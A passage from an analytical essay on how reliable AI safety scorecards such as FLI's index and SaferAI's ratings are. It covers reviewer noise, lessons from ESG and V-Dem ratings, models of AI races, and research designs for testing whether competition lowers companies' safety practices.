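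If so, some of their confidential grades can be worked out. Google DeepMind scored 1.8 for risk assessment, and the only two letters with that average are a C+ and a D+. OpenAI's 2.2 requires two grades at least as far apart, such as a B- and a C-. In both cases, two experts with the same evidence differed by at least a full letter. A one-letter gap has a standard deviation of about 0.7, the same as in the divided panel above.

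In information sharing, every company's score was exactly the value of a letter grade. Probably only one reviewer graded the domain, although several could have agreed about all seven companies. Almost half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta may therefore have come from one person's judgement.

#### Which changes are too big to be noise?

If three reviewers grade each domain and usually differ as much as the divided panel, the standard error for a domain is about 0.41. If the errors in the six domains are also unrelated, the standard error is about 0.17 for the overall score and about 0.24 for the difference in overall score between two editions graded by entirely different people.

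By this standard, the changes in the top three companies' scores between December 2025 and July 2026, all 0.07 or smaller, are indistinguishable from noise, as is Meta's gain of 0.22. The falls of 0.52 at xAI and 0.55 at DeepSeek are more than twice the standard error, so chance differences between reviewers are less likely to explain them. The standard error is a rough figure based on an invented spread, and the true error may well be smaller because most reviewers stay on from one edition to the next.

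Reviewers can differ in how strictly they grade overall and in how they judge particular companies. A strict reviewer might mark every company half a grade lower than a colleague would. If that reviewer grades all nine companies, the strictness doesn't change their order, but all nine scores may rise when the reviewer leaves. A reviewer who is unusually hard on one company, perhaps because of its military contracts, can also change the order.

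SaferAI's published scores are also somewhat unstable. Between 24 June and 17 July 2025, its overall scores fell by one point for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, two for Google DeepMind and four for Meta, although none of these companies seems to have replaced its framework in those weeks. SaferAI reduced its criteria from 66 to 65 around then, which may explain part of the change.

Scores on single criteria changed much more than the totals. Meta's score for its policy on pausing fell from 90% in June to 50% in the later paper, apparently for the same text. OpenAI's score for covering known risks rose from 30% to 63%, while its overall score fell by one point. Totals are steadier because they average out many changes, so a one-point change in a total carries very little information.

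### What sustainability ratings show about disagreement

Investors have long had a similar problem with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared the ratings of six agencies, including MSCI, Sustainalytics and S&P Global. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Unlike the correlations for AI scorecards, these come from hundreds of companies, so chance can't explain them.

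Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores into an overall rating. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
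| Scope | One agency counts lobbying and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weights | Both count lobbying, but one thinks it matters more | 6% |

A reader can deal with differences in scope and weights by choosing the rating that covers the right subjects, or by reweighting the published category scores. Disagreement about measurement is harder to deal with. If one agency finds a company's labour practices good and another finds them poor, at least one of them may be using a bad measure.

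The scorecards disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind mostly because they differ in scope, and which of the two companies ranks higher on SaferAI's scorecard depends on the weights. But FLI and SaferAI also differ on measurement, since their judgements of the same frameworks moved in opposite directions. The AI scorecards cover too few companies for reliable percentages like those in the table.

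The study also found a "rater effect". An agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, even where other agencies disagreed. An agency's overall impression of a company seems to influence how it judges the details. FLI's reviewers might be prone to this, because they see the companies' names and grade a whole domain at once. A reviewer who trusts Anthropic may read an ambiguous passage in its policy more generously than the same passage in xAI's. SaferAI's researchers know the names too, but the quotations they publish make favouritism easier to spot.

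### How V-Dem makes experts comparable

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, has the same problem as FLI on a much larger scale. Thousands of experts rate countries on questions such as how free the press is, usually on a scale with about five levels. V-Dem aims for at least five experts per question and country. An expert on Norway and an expert on Peru may have very different ideas of what counts as a 3, and experts join and leave over the years. V-Dem uses three main tools to make their ratings comparable:

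- Overlapping coders. Some experts also rate a second country over many years, or several other countries for a single year. Their ratings link groups of experts who would otherwise have nothing in common.
- Test vignettes. Experts rate short descriptions of invented countries. The descriptions are the same for everyone, so differences in the ratings must come from the experts.
- A statistical model. V-Dem assumes that each country has a true level of, say, press freedom in a given year, which experts perceive with some error. The model estimates where each expert draws the line between a 2 and a 3, and how reliable each expert is. It gives more weight to the reliable ones and produces a range of plausible values along with each estimate.

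Suppose a vignette describes a country where newspapers criticise the government but avoid the army. One expert rates it 3 and another rates it 2. If the first expert then rates one real country 3 and the second rates a different real country 2, the model will tend to treat the two countries as similar, even though the raw ratings differ.

These tools haven't ended the arguments about change over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade when they used more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic. Researchers from V-Dem disagreed, arguing that the objective measures miss subtler forms of decline and that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism. Letter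 grades from seven reviewers are certainly open to the same kind of dispute, since even thousands of experts and a sophisticated model haven't settled it.

### Which remedies could a panel of seven adopt?

Vignettes would be the easiest to adopt. FLI could write descriptions of three or four invented companies and have every reviewer grade them in each edition. One company might have a firm pause commitment but no outside testing, and another the reverse. If returning reviewers gave these companies lower grades than in the previous edition, the reviewers would have become stricter. FLI would need to change the names and minor details each time so that reviewers didn't repeat their earlier answers.

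Overlap is feasible too. Reviewers already seem to grade every company in their domains, so FLI mainly needs overlap between editions. A new reviewer could grade the previous edition's sheets before starting on the current ones, which would show how their grades compare with those of the reviewer who left. FLI could also have at least one reviewer grade all six domains. That would be a lot of work for a volunteer, so FLI might have to pay them.

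There is too little data to fit V-Dem's full statistical model. Three reviewers grading nine companies produce 27 grades per domain, from which the model would have to estimate nine company scores, each reviewer's reliability and each reviewer's cut-offs between a dozen or so letter grades. A simple correction for each reviewer's strictness, based on the vignettes, would be more realistic.

Adding reviewers would reduce the error, but slowly. If their grades were spread as widely as the divided panel's, FLI would need about 23 reviewers per domain to get the standard error down to 0.15.

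Publishing the spread of scores would take very little effort. FLI could keep individual grades confidential and still publish one standard deviation per domain, pooled across all nine companies, which would reveal far less about individual grades than the exact averages did in July 2025. SaferAI could have two researchers score a few frameworks separately and publish how often their scores differed before they discussed them.

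## Could a change in scores be put down to competition?

The scores published so far are not enough to attribute a change to competition. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has given only 30 overall scores, and competition would have to move a company's score by about two letter-grade steps before a statistical test could reliably detect the effect. Competition could push scores up or down, and other causes, such as new laws, could produce much the same pattern. The timing of changes in companies' commitments is more promising evidence, but no published study seems to have used it, or any other method, to measure how competition affects real AI companies' safety practices.

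### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

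A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. The teams then settle on a safety level as follows:

1. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
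2. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
3. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. With n equally placed teams, that has a probability of 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n.
4. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

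With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose complete safety, but five would choose a safety level of only 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For the same µ and e, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
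| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These figures aren't forecasts, but they show that extra rivals usually make the race more dangerous. (The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.)

The table also shows that the danger tends to increase as the teams know more about one another. If everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a winner with a lead of 0.6 has a safety level of 0.6, which falls to 0.1 if the lead shrinks to 0.1. The model therefore predicts that a leader is least cautious when a rival is close behind.

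### Newer models and an experiment

Later models agree only partly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Its own analysis divides the incentive to race into three parts, which come from impatience, risks that fall on others and the contest with rivals. An AI company with no rivals might still be impatient and careless about harm to the public, so low safety scores aren't necessarily a sign of a race.

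*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (where neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone), and the firms can keep to a safe pace out of self-interest. In between, either outcome is possible, so two equally competitive industries could behave very differently.

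OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 fits this model, since OpenAI had just judged its AI system to be at the most dangerous level in its framework. But a single pause is weak evidence.

The two papers also disagree about whether information makes a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that it does, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. The findings probably differ because teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level only once. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival speeding up, and a long delay in seeing this lets the rival build a larger lead first.

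In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a simple race. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

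Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players in the group with a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60% group, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was barely statistically significant in the fullest analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113).

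Players in an experiment don't have lawyers, investors or a reputation to protect, so real companies may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves say the direct evidence on such races is limited.

### Competing to look safe

Companies might also compete on safety itself. A bank choosing between two equally good models may prefer the one that is less likely to embarrass it, and a researcher with several job offers may choose the company with the better reputation. When FLI released its first index, Yoshua Bengio, then one of its reviewers, said such evaluations could "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches" (Hardin 2024, *AI Safety Index Released*). *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that safe AI may bring some profit if customers want it or companies fear costly regulation, but warns that fierce competition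 may distort the calculation.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of the index, offers some indirect evidence. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The researchers suggest that the large developers in the middle of the ranking want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If safety scores work the same way, competition might raise the lowest scores without raising the highest.

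A company can feel both kinds of pressure at once. If the race for speed lowers its score by 0.2 points and the wish to look safe raises it by 0.2, the score stays the same even though competition has affected it in both directions.

### The regression a researcher would want

To separate competition from everything else, a researcher could start with a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with others:

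score(i, t) = company(i) + date(t) + β × exposure(i, t) + error(i, t)

Here i is a company and t is an edition of the scorecard. The terms on the right are as follows:

- The company effect is a fixed number for each company. It absorbs everything permanent about the company, such as its home country.
- The date effect is a fixed number for each edition. It absorbs everything that moves all companies' scores by the same amount, such as a stricter panel.
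- Exposure measures how much competitive pressure the company faced at that date.
- β is the number the researcher wants. If β is −0.2, one extra unit of exposure lowers a company's score by 0.2 points.
- The error is everything else, including differences between reviewers and events at a single company.

#### Why shared pressure disappears

The regression can't detect pressure that affects every company equally. Suppose exposure rises by one unit for every company between two editions, and all scores fall by 0.2 points. A β of −0.2 with no change in the date effect would explain the fall. A β of zero with a date effect that falls by 0.2 would fit equally well, as would a β of +0.1 with a date effect that falls by 0.3.

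The regression can detect only an additional fall in scores at companies that came under more pressure than the rest. This is a severe limitation, because much of the pressure in AI is probably shared. If a breakthrough convinced every company that this was the decisive year, and all of them halved their testing time, β would not show it.

That comparison treats the less exposed companies as a guide to what would have happened without the extra pressure. But if companies copy their rivals, as the players in the experiment did, cuts at the more exposed companies lead to cuts at the less exposed ones. The gap between the two groups then shrinks, and the regression underestimates the effect of the race.

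#### How to measure exposure

The researcher therefore needs a measure of exposure that differs between companies and changes over time. None of the obvious candidates is very good:

| Measure | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the leading model | Shows who is falling behind | The leader always has a gap of zero, even with a rival right behind it |
| Gap to the nearest rival | Closest to the model by Armstrong and colleagues | Treats a company just ahead the same as one just behind |
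| Share of revenue that depends on AI | Shows how much losing would hurt | Changes slowly, so the company effect absorbs most of it |
| Better models released by rivals in the past six months | The company can't control it | Almost the same for all companies near the bottom |

The data for the two gaps already exist. The Future of Life Institute obtained past rankings from Arena when it chose companies for its July 2026 edition.

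A company's gap to its rivals also depends on its own safety practices. A company that skips a month of testing can release its model sooner and climb the rankings. The data would then show lower safety and a smaller gap to the leader, and a researcher using that gap might conclude that the company had cut corners while under less pressure. A count of rivals' releases avoids this problem because a company can't decide when its rivals release their models.

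### How large would the effect have to be?

The four editions graded six, seven, eight and nine companies, which makes 30 scores. Mistral has only one score, and its company effect would fit that score exactly, which leaves 29 useful scores. The regression would have to use these to estimate eight company effects, three changes between dates and β. Only six companies appear in all four editions.

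A rough example shows how little such data can detect. After company and date effects are subtracted from those six companies' scores, the remaining variation has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. Some of it is reviewer error and some is real change at individual companies. Suppose that only three of the six came under strong competitive pressure after the second edition.

1. For each company, the researcher subtracts the average of the first two scores from the average of the last two. If the errors are unrelated, this change also has a standard deviation of 0.24.
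2. The difference between the average changes of the two groups has a standard error of 0.24 × √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.20.
3. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.55 points.

A more exact calculation for such small groups gives over 0.7 points. One grade step, such as from C+ to C, is about 0.3 points, so competition would have to lower a company's grade by roughly two steps. By comparison, none of the top three companies lost more than 0.07 points between the last two editions.

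To detect an effect of 0.1 points by the same method, the researcher would need about 90 companies in each group, and far fewer companies than that build frontier models. Collecting enough data on the same six companies would take about 120 editions, or 60 years at FLI's current rate. The example also understates the difficulty, because it ignores the changes in FLI's indicators after the first edition.

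A null result from these scores would therefore be very weak evidence that competition does no harm. Competition could be doing real damage to safety practices at every company, with an effect on scores still far too small for the regression to detect.

### Other explanations for the same scores

Between December 2025 and July 2026, the three leaders' scores barely moved, Meta's rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52. Several accounts fit part of this pattern:

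| Explanation | What it predicts | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Race | The most exposed companies fall furthest | Badly if exposure means having a close rival; possibly well if it means falling behind |
| Learning | Companies replace rules that didn't work, and scores hold steady or rise | Fits the leaders and perhaps Meta, but not xAI |
| Politics | Companies in the same country move together | Badly, since Meta and xAI are both American |
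| New law | Companies improve on whatever the law requires, close to the deadline | Fits Meta, but xAI faced the same deadlines |
| Change of leadership | One company changes course soon after a change at the top | Could fit Meta or xAI, depending on dates |
| Reactivity | Companies with low grades improve, starting with the cheapest items | Fits Meta and the leaders, but not xAI |

The scores support the race explanation less than its proponents might expect. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close rival should be the least careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the obvious candidates for that position, yet their scores held steady. But the scores may be the wrong measure, because all three companies weakened their pause commitments and FLI's grades barely reflected it.

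The changes in scores fit better with a race in which companies cut back on safety when they fall behind. DeepSeek had no model in Arena's top ten, and its score dropped slightly more than xAI's. But neither drop clearly reflects worse practices, since DeepSeek disclosed very little in either edition and xAI didn't answer the latest survey.

Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from a D+ to a C-, while xAI's fell from a D+ to a D. New law should have helped both companies. It may have set a minimum that both met, but it can't explain why their grades moved in opposite directions.

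Politics is harder to rule out than the table suggests, because it doesn't affect all American companies equally. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model. When a government punishes one company for caution, researchers using a regression could easily mistake that pressure for pressure from rivals. Politics can also be part of the race. If a government tells companies to hurry because China is catching up, competition between countries is affecting safety through policy.

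Meta's scores moved in opposite directions on two scorecards. Wan and colleagues report that Meta had dramatically changed its organisation by late 2025, so new management might explain its rising FLI score. But its transparency score halved between 2024 and 2025, falling by 29 points. New managers could have tightened safety while becoming more secretive, or the two scorecards could be measuring different things. The dates of Meta's internal decisions would help to settle this, but outsiders mostly don't have them.

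### Do companies change because someone grades them?

Reactivity is a change in behaviour caused by being rated. It is an awkward alternative to competition as an explanation for a change in scores, because the scorecard itself would be causing the changes it measures.

The best evidence comes from other industries. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied how several hundred firms responded to environmental ratings meant for socially responsible investors. They used an expansion in the rating agency's coverage, which gave some firms ratings for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. They expected poorly rated firms to respond most, especially where improvement was cheap. According to Chicago Booth's *One way to tame polluters*, firms with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than firms with good ratings or none.

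A later study by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, also described by Chicago Booth, found that rated firms cut their emissions more when their peers were rated too. That looks like competition to appear clean. Ratings also seemed to affect some unrated firms with rated peers. If the same happens in AI, the companies FLI leaves out aren't a reliable comparison group for the ones it grades.

Ratings can also make good performers worse. In the early 1990s, the rating agency KLD labeled companies generous if they gave at least 1.5% of their pretax profits to charity. Ben Lewis and Chad Carlos report in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that these companies then cut their giving by about a quarter, from over 2% of profits to about 1.5%. Companies without the label didn't make a similar change. Lewis and Carlos suspect that managers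 feared looking careless with shareholders' money and didn't want the extra scrutiny.

If investors came to see Anthropic's first place on a scorecard as a sign that it spent too much on safety, Anthropic might do less safety work, and its score would fall. A researcher could mistake this for the effect of a race, even though the grade caused it.

Companies can also raise a score without improving the practices it is meant to measure. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, describes how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* rankings. Schools moved money towards whatever the rankings counted, such as scholarships for applicants with high test scores. Some put students with weaker scores into part-time programmes, which the rankings didn't count at the time. Others temporarily hired their own graduates to raise their employment figures.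 An AI company could similarly raise its score by writing a longer safety framework or answering a survey, without changing how it tests its models.

#### Evidence from AI companies

The clearest case in AI concerns disclosure. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), Wan and colleagues write that companies' reports for this second edition revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that every company assessed in both years revealed something new. They attribute much of that year's rise in scores, which extended to every domain, to these disclosures.

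The improvement didn't last. New indicators may explain part of the fall in 2025, but some companies had also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the highest. Companies may respond to a scorecard while it is new and then lose interest. Someone who started measuring at the peak would see a decline that looked like the effect of a race.

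It is harder to find an AI company that changed a safety practice because of a grade. The closest example is the publication of whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) says OpenAI did so only after journalists had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. OpenAI's decision to publish should therefore be credited to the press rather than to a grade.

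Anthropic's case looks more like a response to the index. In July 2025, FLI criticised the lack of public whistleblowing policies. By that December, Anthropic had shared more details of its policy and promised to publish it, and by July 2026 it had done so. But campaigners were asking for the same thing in *Call on AI companies*, and California's SB 53 had started to require anonymous reporting channels. Their appeal cited FLI's index, so the index may have influenced Anthropic partly through the campaigners.

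Another way to look for reactivity is to check whether companies followed the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) recommendations. In December 2025 FLI told Meta to answer its survey and share more robust testing, and by July 2026 Meta had made progress on both. FLI had also given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a harder recommendation, to make the danger thresholds in their frameworks measurable, and in July 2026 it repeated this advice to all three. Companies seem to make the easier changes first, as Chatterji and Toffel expected, though Meta may have had its own reasons for testing more.

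Tegmark, FLI's chair, told Axios that there had initially been little or no interest in taking part in the survey, and that the participation of more than half the companies "shows that they care". Companies may just want a better grade. Either way, a rise in scores from answering surveys could offset a fall caused by a race, and neither change would be visible in the total.

### Better research designs

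#### Dating changes against rivals' releases

A researcher could list every change that weakened a safety framework and check whether these changes tend to follow rivals' releases. The exact date of a change is much more informative than a score published twice a year. SB 53 should make the list easier to compile, since it requires large developers to publish and explain material changes.

Suppose a company made eight weakening changes over two years, and a quarter of the days in that period fell within a month after a rival overtook it. If the timing of the changes were random, about two of the eight would fall on those days. Six or more would do so by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so finding six would be strong evidence of a link.

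The result depends on which releases are counted. Companies now publish new models so often that three-quarters of all days might fall within a month of some rival's release. We would then expect six of the eight changes to fall that close to a release by chance. It would be better to count only releases that clearly overtook the company's own models, and to define what qualifies before looking at the dates.

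The researcher should also check the dates of the company's own releases. Anthropic narrowed its protections against insiders just before it released its Claude 4 models, and xAI dropped its draft thresholds a month after releasing a model that exceeded them. Both changes have a simpler possible explanation, which is that a company loosens a promise when it becomes hard to keep, whatever its rivals are doing. If weakening changes cluster around companies' own releases and not around their rivals', competition becomes a less convincing explanation. A company's releases will sometimes coincide with a rival's, because companies often time their launches to answer each other.

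This method would miss gradual pressure. A company that expects to lose its lead next year might weaken its framework now, well before any rival's release. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for its 2026 rewrite.

#### Scoring old documents blind

SaferAI's criteria could help with the problem of changing scoring standards. A researcher would collect every version of every company's framework and remove all dates and names, including product names. Several graders would then score the documents in random order against the same criteria. Since they wouldn't know which version came first, they couldn't grade later versions more strictly or expect them to be worse.

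At least two people should grade each document, and each grader should score a few documents twice without being told. The differences between these scores would show how much of any change is noise. This would be more rigorous than asking FLI's current panel to grade its old sheets again, because those sheets identify the companies.

The blinding would be imperfect because anyone who follows the field would recognise Anthropic's policy from its structure. The graders might have to come from outside AI, perhaps from aviation safety or insurance. Language models could score hundreds of documents cheaply, but their training data may include the frameworks and commentary on them. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to find information about companies and still had to review all of it by hand.

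Blind scoring would also cover only what companies wrote. It could show that frameworks had weakened, but linking this to competition would still require a measure of how exposed each company was to competition, or the dates of rivals' releases.

#### Counting releases instead of companies

A researcher could treat each new model as one observation. If nine companies each released five models over two years, there would be 45 observations with exact dates. For each model, the researcher would record how recently a rival had overtaken the company, and either how many days outside testers had with the model or whether the company published its safety report on time.

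This would measure conduct, and it could cover the same company both with and without strong pressure. But companies rarely publish how much time their testers had, so auditors or regulators would need to supply much of the data. Forty-five models from nine companies also provide less information than 45 independent cases, because a company that is careless with one model is likely to be careless with its others.

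#### Using FLI's expansion to test for reactivity

Chatterji and Toffel's approach could work in AI too. FLI added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. A researcher could score each company's public documents from before and after FLI added it, and do the same for similar companies that FLI hadn't graded, such as Cohere or Moonshot. If the added companies improved while the others didn't, that would be evidence of reactivity. Three companies are far too few for a firm answer, and FLI doesn't choose them at random, so the approach would become useful only if the index grew considerably.

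#### Registering the analysis in advance

Whichever design they choose, researchers should commit to their measures publicly before they see the results. Four measures of exposure and five ways to define a weakened commitment give 20 possible tests. Even if competition had no effect, about one of them, on average, would be significant at the 5% level.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered the predictions for their experiment, so readers can tell that the findings about opponents and falling behind came from a later search and can treat them as ideas to test again. A study of whether AI companies are racing would be easy to dismiss without that safeguard, because there are so few companies and opinions on the question are so strong.
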